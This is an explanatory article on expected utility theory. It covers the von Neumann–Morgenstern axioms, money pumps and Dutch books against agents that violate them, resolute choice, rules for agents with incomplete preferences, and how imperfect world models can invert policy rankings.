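# Approximate Utility Maximisers with Imperfect Models: How They Decide over Time and When They Can Be Exploited

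## What is an expected utility maximiser, and what counts as exploiting one?

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that assigns every possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks its options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use it as their standard model of rational choice under uncertainty for people, firms and programs. The ideal agent has an exact utility function, exact probabilities and unlimited time to compute. Real agents have none of these, and they make long series of decisions in which an early mistake affects later choices. How much such an agent loses, and whether an opponent or its own planning can cause the loss, depends on whether the problem lies in its utility function, its probabilities or its limited computing time.

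### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theory starts from preferences and derives utilities from them. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M. The agent strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M, if L ≽ M but not M ≽ L. It is indifferent between them, written L ~ M, if both L ≽ M and M ≽ L. The lottery pL + (1−p)N leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

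In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions on preferences that make an agent an expected utility maximiser. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states them in this form:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. If L ≻ M and 0 < p < 1, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N.
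- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still decides the matter. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N.

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) suggests that completeness looks doubtful when an agent has to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people live to sixty. Continuity sounds wrong to people who would refuse any gamble between death and $10, although the same people would cross a road, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

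Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. You can choose either $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the certain $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Their switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way.

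The theorem itself is short. Take a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o),

where L(o) is the probability that L gives to outcome o and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit: au + b, with a positive, serves just as well.

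The encyclopedia's example uses three holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then find the probability p at which you are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. This value also determines your preferences between gambles you have never considered. An even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff has expected utility 0.875, and a 90% chance of Cardiff with a 10% chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 0.9, so you must prefer the second gamble. The proof of the theorem uses the same method. Continuity guarantees that each outcome is equivalent to some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Independence lets you substitute these gambles for the outcomes in any lottery. You can then compare lotteries by their chances of giving the best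 outcome.

This is a representation theorem. An agent that obeys the axioms behaves as if it maximised the expectation of u, whether or not it ever computes u. If an agent breaks an axiom, no such function fits its preferences, but that alone does not imply that it will lose anything. The Allais chooser, for example, violates independence without losing any money. Thornley makes this point against a common claim in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The theorem is not about dominated strategies. Showing that a violation leads to a loss requires a further argument about particular offers and how the agent handles them, and the premises of that argument may be false.

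Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the result a coherence theorem, but his reason for expecting real agents to conform also goes beyond the theorem. He argues that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way round the cycle, and that competition may weed such agents out. This claim about selection is an empirical conjecture that the mathematics does not support.

### Choosing more than once

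The axioms concern preferences at a single moment, but trading round a cycle takes several decisions. A decision tree shows choices in the order they arise, with a branch for each option. The encyclopedia's example is Ulysses, who is about to sail past the sirens. He can order his crew to tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail free. If he sails free, he will have to choose again once he hears the song, between carrying on home and staying on the island for good. Suppose he now values getting home free at 1, getting home tied at 0.8 and staying at 0.

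Backward induction solves the tree from its end. Ulysses predicts that by the last choice the song will have changed his preferences and he will stay on the island, so sailing free is worth 0. Ordering the ropes is worth 0.8, so he does that at the first choice. A naive Ulysses would set out on the best path through the tree, which is worth 1, and end up on the island.

The method relies on a forecast of the agent's own later behaviour. If Ulysses has a chance r of resisting the song, sailing free is worth r, and the mast is the better choice as long as r is below 0.8. If r is actually 0.1 but he estimates it at 0.7, he still chooses the mast and loses nothing, whereas an estimate of 0.85 leads him to sail free and lose 0.7 in expected utility. Errors of similar size can therefore cause a large loss or none, depending on whether they change the agent's choice.

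Trees become unmanageable quickly: ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ paths. A Markov decision process avoids this by treating all situations with the same future prospects as one state. In the version that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses, it consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards. A policy π specifies what the agent does in each state, possibly at random. Its value J(π) is the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

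Maximising the expected discounted sum of rewards is a form of expected utility maximisation. A policy and the transition probabilities together determine a lottery over whole histories, and the utility of each history is its discounted sum of rewards.

A reward of 1 at every step forever has value 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This value is called the effective horizon, H, and is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, recall that the discount can be treated as a chance of 1−γ that the process stops at each step. H is then the average number of steps before it stops.

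A machine is either working or broken. While it works, its owner can run it fast, for a reward of 1 per step, or slowly, for 0.6. Each fast step breaks it with probability 0.1, slow steps never break it, and a broken machine yields no further reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Always running slowly is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Always running fast is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26, because each step multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.9 for the discount and by 0.9 for the chance that the machine still works. Backward induction still applies, as the rule that a state's value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Running fast for one step and slowly from then on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.86, so even one fast step is worse than always running slowly.

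### Where approximation enters

Different errors can lead the owner to the same bad decision. Every row of the table except the first contains exactly one error.

| What the owner calculates with | Always fast | Always slow | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 5.26 | 6.00 | slow |
| Breakdown probability taken as 0.02 | 8.47 | 6.00 | fast |
| Reward for slow running taken as 0.5 | 5.26 | 5.00 | fast |
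| True figures, but only the first two steps counted | 1.81 | 1.14 | fast |

The wrong breakdown probability is an error in the owner's internal model, the estimate of how likely each next state is given the present state and action. The usual yardstick for such errors is total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|. It is also the largest disagreement between P and Q about the probability of any event. Lobel and Parr work with an equivalent picture: lay one distribution over the other, and the distance is 1 minus the overlap. Identical distributions are at distance 0, and distributions with nothing in common are at distance 1. After a fast step the true chances of working and broken are 0.9 and 0.1, and the owner's are 0.98 and 0.02. The overlap is 0.92 and the distance 0.08. The model error δ is the largest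 such distance over all states and actions, here also 0.08. (Lobel and Parr state their results in terms of the full sum of differences, without the half, so their figure for the same machine would be 0.16.)

The wrong reward is a utility error. Its size η, here 0.1, is the largest gap between the two functions on a common scale. Levine's example of a delivery drone shows how a utility error differs from a model error. A drone with the friendly goal of delivering a pizza is still unsafe if its map marks a highway as the destination.

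Probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other, whatever the facts are. The owner's 0.98 and 0.02 are mistaken, but they add up to 1 and would be correct for some possible machine. If an owner gave 0.8 to "still working" and 0.1 to "broken", knowing that there was no third possibility, those probabilities could not be correct for any machine. Writers call probabilities coherent if they obey the probability laws and preferences coherent if they obey the expected utility axioms, so an agent can be coherent in both senses and still be badly wrong about the world.

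In the last row, every figure is right but the search is too short. Levine counts the need for unbounded computation as a serious drawback of the classical picture, since updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. An agent that simplifies its calculations differently from one decision to the next may even make choices that fit no utility function. The natural measure in that case is the axiom violation ε, the amount by which the agent's preferences violate an axiom.

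### Three kinds of exploitation

The literature uses the word "exploitation" for three different misfortunes.

One kind of exploitation is a sure loss. A money pump is a sequence of choices, each in line with the agent's preferences, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges the candidate $20 for each of three swaps, after which the candidate has the original contract and $60 less. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The exploiter needs to know only the agent's preferences or odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, the loss is certain only if the parties actually place and settle the bets, so an agent that meets no clever bookmaker,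 or declines to bet, keeps its money.

A consistent agent can still lose on average to a better-informed party. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a bet that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Suppose an agent puts the chance of heads at 0.4 and repeatedly sells this bet for £0.40 to a buyer who knows the coin is fair. The agent loses 10p per toss on average. Over 1,000 tosses it will lose between £50 and £150 with probability 0.999, though it may well come out ahead on any one toss. Its probabilities for heads and tails, 0.4 and 0.6, are coherent, so no finite set of bets on the coin at its own odds could guarantee a loss. Gustafsson does not count such cases against an agent's rationality, since anyone can lose to someone who knows more. For the same reason, he requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole scheme in advance.

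The third kind, value inversion, needs no other party. Write J for the true value of a policy and Ĵ for its value according to the agent's model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* classes a model as exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The machine's owner believes the breakdown probability is 0.02, and so rates fast running 2.47 above slow running, when in truth it is 0.74 below. Optimising under the wrong model is enough to lead the owner to the worse policy, even if nobody offers a trade. Two reward functions can disagree about a pair of policies in the same way, as in the third row of the table, and the paper takes its definition from earlier work that used this pattern to define reward hacking. Small inversions may not matter in practice, so the paper also gives a graded version of the definition, in which the believed gap and the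 true gap must both exceed a tolerance τ. The owner's inversion counts for any τ below 0.74.

This definition is easier to meet than the other two, because it requires only that an inverted pair exist somewhere in the set of policies under comparison. Such a pair may not harm the agent. If the model's top-ranked policy is also the best in reality, the agent adopts it, and mistakes in the order of the policies below it don't affect what the agent does.

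## How can an agent that breaks the axioms be led into a sure loss?

An exploiter who knows an agent's preferences can arrange a series of offers so that the agent follows those preferences at every step and still ends up paying for something it already had. Which series works depends on how the agent plans.

### Cyclic preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a dean with three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate holds the full professorship. She prefers the assistant post to it because the pay is much better. But she also prefers the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up brings more prestige for only slightly less pay. She is therefore willing to pay the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from full to assistant, then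 to associate, then back to full. If she makes all three, she ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

The scheme depends on her judging each offer as if it were the last. A candidate who knew all three offers in advance would escape by refusing the second, not the first as a common objection supposes. At the third offer she would pay to go from associate back to full, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship and $60 gone. She would rather stop at the assistant post with $20 gone, so she will refuse the second offer. Because she can foresee this, she accepts the first. She has then paid $20 for a contract that she prefers to her old one, which is an ordinary purchase.

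Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, showed that a persistent exploiter can still exploit a candidate who reasons this way. Suppose the dean makes offers in three rounds and repeats any offer that she refuses, and only the return to the full professorship costs money. In the last round she will accept whatever he offers, because she always prefers it to what she holds. Reasoning backwards, she sees that refusing the assistant post in the first round would leave her with the associate post at the end, while accepting it would leave her with the full professorship less $20, which she prefers. She therefore accepts all three offers and pays $20 for the contract she started with.

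This calculation depends on a forecast of what she would do after refusing the first offer, but by her own reasoning that refusal would be a mistake. Having just made a mistake, she would have some reason to doubt that she would choose well next time, and once she doubted it, the forecast would fail.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes the weak point by moving the payment to the start. The dean makes up to three offers, and he stops as soon as she accepts one. The table is easiest to read from the bottom row up.

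| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she expects to end with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship | Full, less $20 | Associate | Accept |
| 2. Swap it for the associate post | Associate | Assistant | Accept |
| 3. Swap it for the assistant post | Assistant | Full | Accept |

She pays $20 at once, although three refusals would have left her with the same contract for free. Her reasoning no longer relies on trusting herself after a mistake. Suppose refusing offer 1 were sensible. She would then reach offer 2 still trusting herself. If refusing offer 2 were also sensible, she would reach offer 3 and take the assistant post. But she prefers the associate post to the assistant post, so she would accept offer 2. And she prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, so refusing offer 1 was not sensible.

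The loss can be very large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series of offers so that the last possible offer is the assistant post for 1 cent, the one before it is the associate post for 2 cents, the one before that is the full professorship for 3 cents, and so on back to an opening offer of the full professorship for $1,000,000.02. She accepts the opening offer. This assumes that one more cent never changes her preferences between the posts, however much the contracts already cost. A candidate with a $5,000 salary would presumably stop caring about prestige long before the price reached a million dollars, and the dean can take money from her only up to the price at which her preferences stop being cyclic.

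The upfront pump fails against the short-sighted candidate in the original story. She sees no point in paying $20 for what she already has, refuses the associate post because she likes it less, and then takes the assistant post without paying anything. The dean therefore has to know how the candidate plans as well as what she prefers.

Arif Ahmed proposed a rule that would protect the far-sighted candidate, which is to avoid, where possible, any option that may end in a result you would not pick if you could choose among all plans at once. Nobody would pick the full professorship less $20 when the full professorship itself was available, so the rule tells her to refuse the opening offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a scheme in which the rule does not help. The candidate will be given one of the three contracts by a draw with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean asks for $20 to leave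 her alone. If she refuses, he will wait for the result and then offer her, for $40, whichever contract she prefers to the one she drew. She would accept in all three cases, and each contract would still be equally likely, so she would have the same chances as before and $40 less. She therefore pays the $20. Ahmed's rule does not forbid this, because refusing also leads to a result that she would not pick from the full list of plans.

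Transitivity can fail without a strict cycle. A candidate might prefer a full professorship to an associate one and an associate one to an assistant one, yet be indifferent between assistant and full. If taking $1 off the full professorship makes it worse than the assistant post but leaves it better than the associate post, she has a strict cycle and the upfront pump applies. Another candidate might prefer full to associate but be indifferent between the assistant post and each of the other two. Creating a strict cycle then takes two cuts. Taking $1 off the full professorship puts it below the assistant post, and then taking a few cents off the assistant post puts that below the associate post. All other violations involve options that the candidate cannot rank at all, and the pump for completeness is more disputed.

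### Independence

The common ratio lotteries are four gambles, each of which pays nothing if it does not pay the stated prize:

- A: an 80% chance of $4,000
- B: $3,000 for sure
- C: a 20% chance of $4,000
- D: a 25% chance of $3,000

C amounts to a 25% chance of playing A, and D to a 25% chance of getting B. B is appealing because it removes the risk of ending up with nothing. That risk is high under both C and D, so someone who prefers B to A may well prefer C to D for its larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. With u($0) = 0, preferring B to A requires u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000). Preferring C to D requires 0.2 u($4,000) > 0.25 u($3,000), and multiplying by four gives the opposite, 0.8 u($4,000) > u($3,000).

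Suppose an agent with these preferences holds D, and a draw with a 25% chance of success decides whether it gets B or nothing. An exploiter charges $10 to replace D with C, so that success in the same draw now leads to A. If the draw fails, the agent gets nothing and has lost $10. If it succeeds, the exploiter charges another $10 to swap A for B, and the agent pays because it prefers the certain $3,000. It now has B, which D would have given it anyway, but has paid $20. Whatever happens, the agent ends up with less money than if it had kept D, and its average loss is $12.50.

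An agent with foresight refuses the first payment in this scheme. It predicts that it will swap A for B after a successful draw, so paying for C would leave it with D minus the fees, when it already has D for free.

In the stronger version, the agent starts with C, the lottery it prefers. The exploiter asks for $10 in return for not offering a swap later. If the agent refuses and the draw succeeds, the exploiter will offer to swap A for B at no charge. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay now means ending up with D. It therefore pays, as long as it prefers C less $10 to D. It could have kept C for free by refusing both offers, so it is $10 worse off whether the draw succeeds or fails.

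The agent pays to prevent one of its own later choices, just as Ulysses has himself tied to the mast to prevent one of his. Ulysses's preferences change when he hears the song, whereas this agent ranks the four lotteries the same way throughout and only its options change. The exploiter can charge at most what the agent would give up to have C rather than D, so a small violation of independence allows only a small fee.

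An agent that prefers B to A but is indifferent between C and D also violates the axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* turns this case into the previous one by taking, say, $1 off the $3,000. The agent still prefers $2,999 for sure to A, but it considers a 25% chance of $2,999 worse than D and therefore worse than C. This step uses completeness and transitivity, so the standard argument for independence is no stronger than the arguments for those two axioms.

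Exploiting Allais's choosers takes a different scheme, because they may be indifferent between the two parts of their gambles that differ. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two lotteries an Allais chooser holds. Heads gives it a lottery that pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and nothing on tickets 35 to 100. Tails gives it one that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. In each case the chooser prefers the other lottery from the same pair, and will pay $2 to swap after the toss. But as calculated before the toss, the chances are 50% for $2,400, 16.5% for $2,500 and 33.5% for nothing, with or without the swaps, so the chooser will pay $2 without changing its overall odds.

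Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020) uses a tree of this kind to argue that the Allais preferences are irrational. The tree does not produce a sure loss, because the swap turns out well on some tickets. His later book adds an opening offer in which the exploiter leaves if the chooser pays $1 before the toss. The chooser compares losing $1 with losing $2 on the same odds and pays the $1. It is then worse off on every ticket, heads or tails, than if it had refused every offer.

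### What the pumps assume

All these schemes assume that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what still lies ahead. They also assume that for every strict preference there is some payment small enough not to reverse it. Without this second assumption, an agent could escape by never being willing to pay for anything. If an agent cares only about whole coins and even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask instead for a small chance of receiving one, but the loss is then no longer certain.

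The schemes differ in what they assume about planning.

| Scheme | Works on an agent that knows the tree and reasons backwards | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The dean's three paid swaps | No | The agent treats each offer as its last |
| Repeated offers | Yes | The agent trusts itself even after a mistake |
| Upfront pump for cycles | Yes | The agent trusts itself if it has made no mistake |
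| D to C, then A to B | No | The agent treats each offer as its last |
| Upfront pump starting from C | Yes | The agent trusts itself if it has made no mistake |
| Coin toss for Allais choosers | Yes | The same, and the agent prefers equal odds with more money |

Knowing the tree protects the agent from the schemes marked "No" but exposes it to the others. The holder of C pays $10 only because it expects the later offer.

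*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent into a pointless payment in even one possible situation, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck. It does not claim that anyone is likely to meet these trees. Estimating how much an agent will actually lose requires knowing how often such offers arise, which the pumps don't show.

The decision trees in money pumps also have to be possible. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, worries that they may not be, because they place the same outcome at several points, while final outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares about how it got its contract, "full professorship" after two refusals may not be the same outcome as "full professorship" at the start. Schwarz suggests restricting the argument to an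 agent that cares only about money, for which the trees are clearly possible. Any general rule of choice has to give good results for that agent too, and he thinks maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does.

### Resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the assumption that only what lies ahead matters. A resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole tree at the start and carries it out, including steps it would not take without a plan. The holder of C plans to refuse both offers. If the draw succeeds, it keeps A and has paid nothing, although it would choose B over A in a fresh choice. The resolute candidate refuses all three of the dean's offers and keeps the full professorship.

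*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this approach using a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and always looks only ahead. The essay points out that carrying out plans is enough to stop the pump, so an agent can give up looking only ahead and violate independence safely. It connects this with "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent keeps following the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. The essay originally said that agents who reason backwards were also safe. Elliott Thornley objected that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, as the holder of C does, and the essay now includes a correction.

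Gustafsson replies by asking what the resolute agent prefers once the draw has succeeded and the exploiter offers B for A. If it still prefers B, keeping A goes against its own preference, and the descriptions of A and B already cover everything it cares about. The agent adopted its plan because C was better than D, but D is no longer the alternative. If adopting the plan has instead made it prefer A, it has given up the preferences that the pump was meant to test, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the argument. He takes the same view of the finding that people do not let others pump them repeatedly. He thinks they have changed their preferences, as they should.

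If adopting a plan makes it impossible to depart from it, the agent can bind itself at the start, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The original tree did not contain that option, and the exploiter can choose a tree in which binding oneself is too expensive.

The remaining possibility is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans or about not falling for a money pump. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, since what the agent could have had earlier is a sunk cost. But he allows that history can matter in other ways. For example, a mother with one treat and two children may want to toss a coin for it and stick to the result, even though she would want to toss again if she considered only the children's shares. On his account, the fairness of the toss is part of the outcome, so she is still looking only ahead.

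In the discussion below the LessWrong essay, its author answers that a resolute agent can have preferences over whole trajectories. Such preferences never change, and the agent never acts against them. Such an agent may well be possible, but it is hard to say that it violates independence. In the essay, the author complains that defenders of the axiom can explain away any violation by describing the outcomes more finely, and preferences over trajectories allow just that redescription.

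None of Gustafsson's replies shows that a resolute agent loses money. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, and argues only that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. Resolute choice protects any agent that can manage it from sure loss.

### Infinite series of offers

If an endless series of offers is possible, even an expected utility maximiser seems exploitable. Suppose an exploiter offers an agent $1 again and again without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has collected, but if it never stops, it has to return everything and pay another $1. Taking one more dollar always beats stopping now, so an agent that prefers more money seems bound to go on forever and lose $1. Money-pump arguments would then imply that preferring more money is irrational, when there is nothing wrong with it.

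*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that foresight blocks this scheme too. Suppose that rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, the agent would predict that it would accept all the later ones, so accepting would lose it $1 and refusing would lose it nothing. Rationality would then require it to refuse, which contradicts the supposition. To show that accepting every offer is not even permissible, Gustafsson adds a cautious rule that forbids choosing an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to.

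This leaves open what the agent should do. Wherever it stops, it could have had another dollar by stopping one step later, so every agent forgoes a sure gain. Gustafsson therefore has to distinguish forgoing a gain from paying for something one could have kept, and he counts only the second as exploitation. He suggests, as a sketch, that the agent walk away at the start, because any particular stopping point would look arbitrary once the agent reached it. This is an odd suggestion, since the agent would be turning down free money.

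He also considers having the agent refuse each offer with a small fixed probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the agent is certain to stop eventually and collects $999 on average. But when the random choice is to stop, the agent would prefer to continue, and stopping anyway looks much like the resoluteness that he rejects elsewhere.

### Continuity

An agent that violates continuity can be exploited only by something close to a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers two candy bars to one, prefers either to sudden death, and will not accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. If it is given two bars together with a one-in-a-billion chance of death, it will pay 10 cents to remove the risk, provided that it still prefers two bars less 10 cents to one bar. It will pay the same amount if the chance is one in a trillion. The exploiter can therefore collect a fixed sum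 for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk. However, the agent does get something for its money, because it did not start with two bars free of risk.

In the opposite case, an agent values some prize so highly that it will pay a fixed amount for any chance of winning it. The exploiter can sell this agent a ticket with a tiny chance of winning, but he may occasionally have to hand over the prize.

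Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger principle than the one behind the other pumps, which is that a rational agent never pays for what it could keep for free. The stronger principle adds that a rational agent never pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He finds this compelling, though perhaps less so than the original principle, and concedes that an agent that values one outcome infinitely more than another might have a reason to pay.

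An agent can violate continuity and still be safe from a sure loss, whatever trades it is offered. One example is an agent that follows stochastic leximin, which prefers whichever lottery has the smaller chance of the worst outcome and, if those chances are equal, compares the next worst, and so on. Given a complete and transitive ranking of the outcomes, this rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence and violates only continuity. No real-valued utility function represents such an agent's preferences, yet Gustafsson, citing unpublished work by Kacper Kowalczyk, reports that no money pump can force it into a sure loss.

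## Can an agent that cannot rank all its options avoid exploitation?

An agent that violates completeness has at least two options that it cannot rank, which philosophers call a preferential gap. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may pick either option.

Thornley distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being unable to rank them by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose the first pot if it gains an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function fits the second case, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, even though the person prefers the egg plus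 a dollar to the egg alone.

The test assumes that indifference is transitive. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions a traveller who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1. The traveller can compare every pair of trips, but the test would wrongly indicate a gap in their preferences. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness.

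Gustafsson counts an agent's preferences as complete if it would rank any two options once it compared them, just as a calculator can work out any sum on request without storing every sum. So the agent has a gap in its preferences only if it would still not rank two options after comparing them.

### The completeness pump

Suppose an agent owns the egg and $10. It prefers having both to having the egg alone, but it cannot rank either option against the album. A dealer offers the album in exchange for the egg and the $10, and then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent's preferences allow both swaps. If it accepts both, it has its egg back and is $10 poorer.

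Unlike the pumps for cyclic preferences, this scheme doesn't force the agent to trade. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it cannot rank two options will make both swaps one time in four, so it loses $2.50 on average. The dealer also takes a risk, because one time in four the agent makes only the first swap. The dealer has then sold an album for an egg and $10, which may be less than he wanted for it.

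The simplest protection is to keep what you have unless someone offers you something you prefer. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that people who cannot rank their options put their other goals at risk if they choose arbitrarily, and that sticking to the status quo is the most obvious way to remove the risk. He suggests that some of the status quo bias that behavioural economists report as irrational may be this kind of self-protection. But an agent that follows this rule can miss free money. Suppose it holds only the egg, and the dealer will first offer the album for the egg and then the egg plus $10 for the album. The agent refuses the first swap, so it never gets the $10.

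Gustafsson considers a cautious agent that looks ahead. It avoids an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and cannot lead to anything better. It refuses the dealer's first swap in the original pump because it might end up with only the egg and cannot end up with anything it prefers to the egg and $10. Gustafsson then builds a pump that exploits this caution. The agent starts with the egg, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one. The table should be read from the bottom row up.

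| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses, it may end with | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 and keep the egg | Egg, less $1 | Egg less $2, or album | Accept |
| 2. Pay $2 and keep the egg | Egg, less $2 | Album | Either |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | Album | Egg, or album less $1 | Accept |
| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album, less $1 | Egg | Either |

The agent pays $1 at once, although it could have ended up with the egg for free by refusing four times. This time its preferences and its caution together force it to pay. The scheme works only if the agent might pay $1 at offer 4 for an album it has just refused to take for free.

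### Rules that look back

Thornley replies that an agent can decline to do that. His rule is that the agent never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. In the original pump, an agent that has given up the egg and $10 will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has refused the album won't pay $1 for it, and an agent that has refused to pay $1 for its egg won't pay $2. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg less $1, and the egg is better, so the cautious agent now refuses to pay.

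Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows the decision tree and reasons backwards. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose also that it prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that knew the tree would have seen that every option left after turning down X was worse than X, so it would have taken X and never faced this choice.

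This separates the rule from the resolute choice that McClennen defended, which sometimes requires the agent to choose what it likes less. Gustafsson accepts this difference, and he accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans whenever they don't prefer to deviate. But he sees nothing irrational in deviating, because at offer 4 the free album is no longer available and he regards having refused it as a sunk cost. He may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley needs to show only that an agent with gaps can follow the rule and has a reason to, and avoiding a pointless payment is a reason. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also concludes, from a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari, that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

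Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves theorems about this idea. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss, whatever sequence of offers it receives. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An agent with both properties is invulnerable. Neither the coin-tossing agent nor the agent that always keeps what it has is invulnerable.

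Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent lists at each point the plans that are acceptable given its preferences. It may pick any of these that was not, at some earlier point, strictly worse than another plan on the list. The earlier comparisons only narrow the choice among plans the agent already finds acceptable. In the original pump, "swap once and keep the album" and "swap twice" both look acceptable after the first swap, but the agent rejects "swap twice" because it was worse than keeping the egg and $10.

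The theorems require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. This condition is called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, and it does not require transitivity. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Richard Bradley argues that rationality requires no more than Suzumura consistency. He also proposed the rule for single choices that Petersen adapts.

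Such an agent cannot be exploited in a known decision tree without chance events, even if it never looks ahead. An exploiter could force it into a loss only if the agent's preferences contained a cycle with at least one strict preference, and they do not. Opportunism, however, requires planning, and whether the agent achieves it depends on how it plans.

| How the agent plans | Known tree, no chance events | Known tree with chance events |
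|---|---|---|
| Picks the best plan afresh at each step | Invulnerable | Invulnerable if no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Reasons backwards from the end | Invulnerable | Invulnerable |
| Commits to a plan at the start | Invulnerable | Invulnerable |

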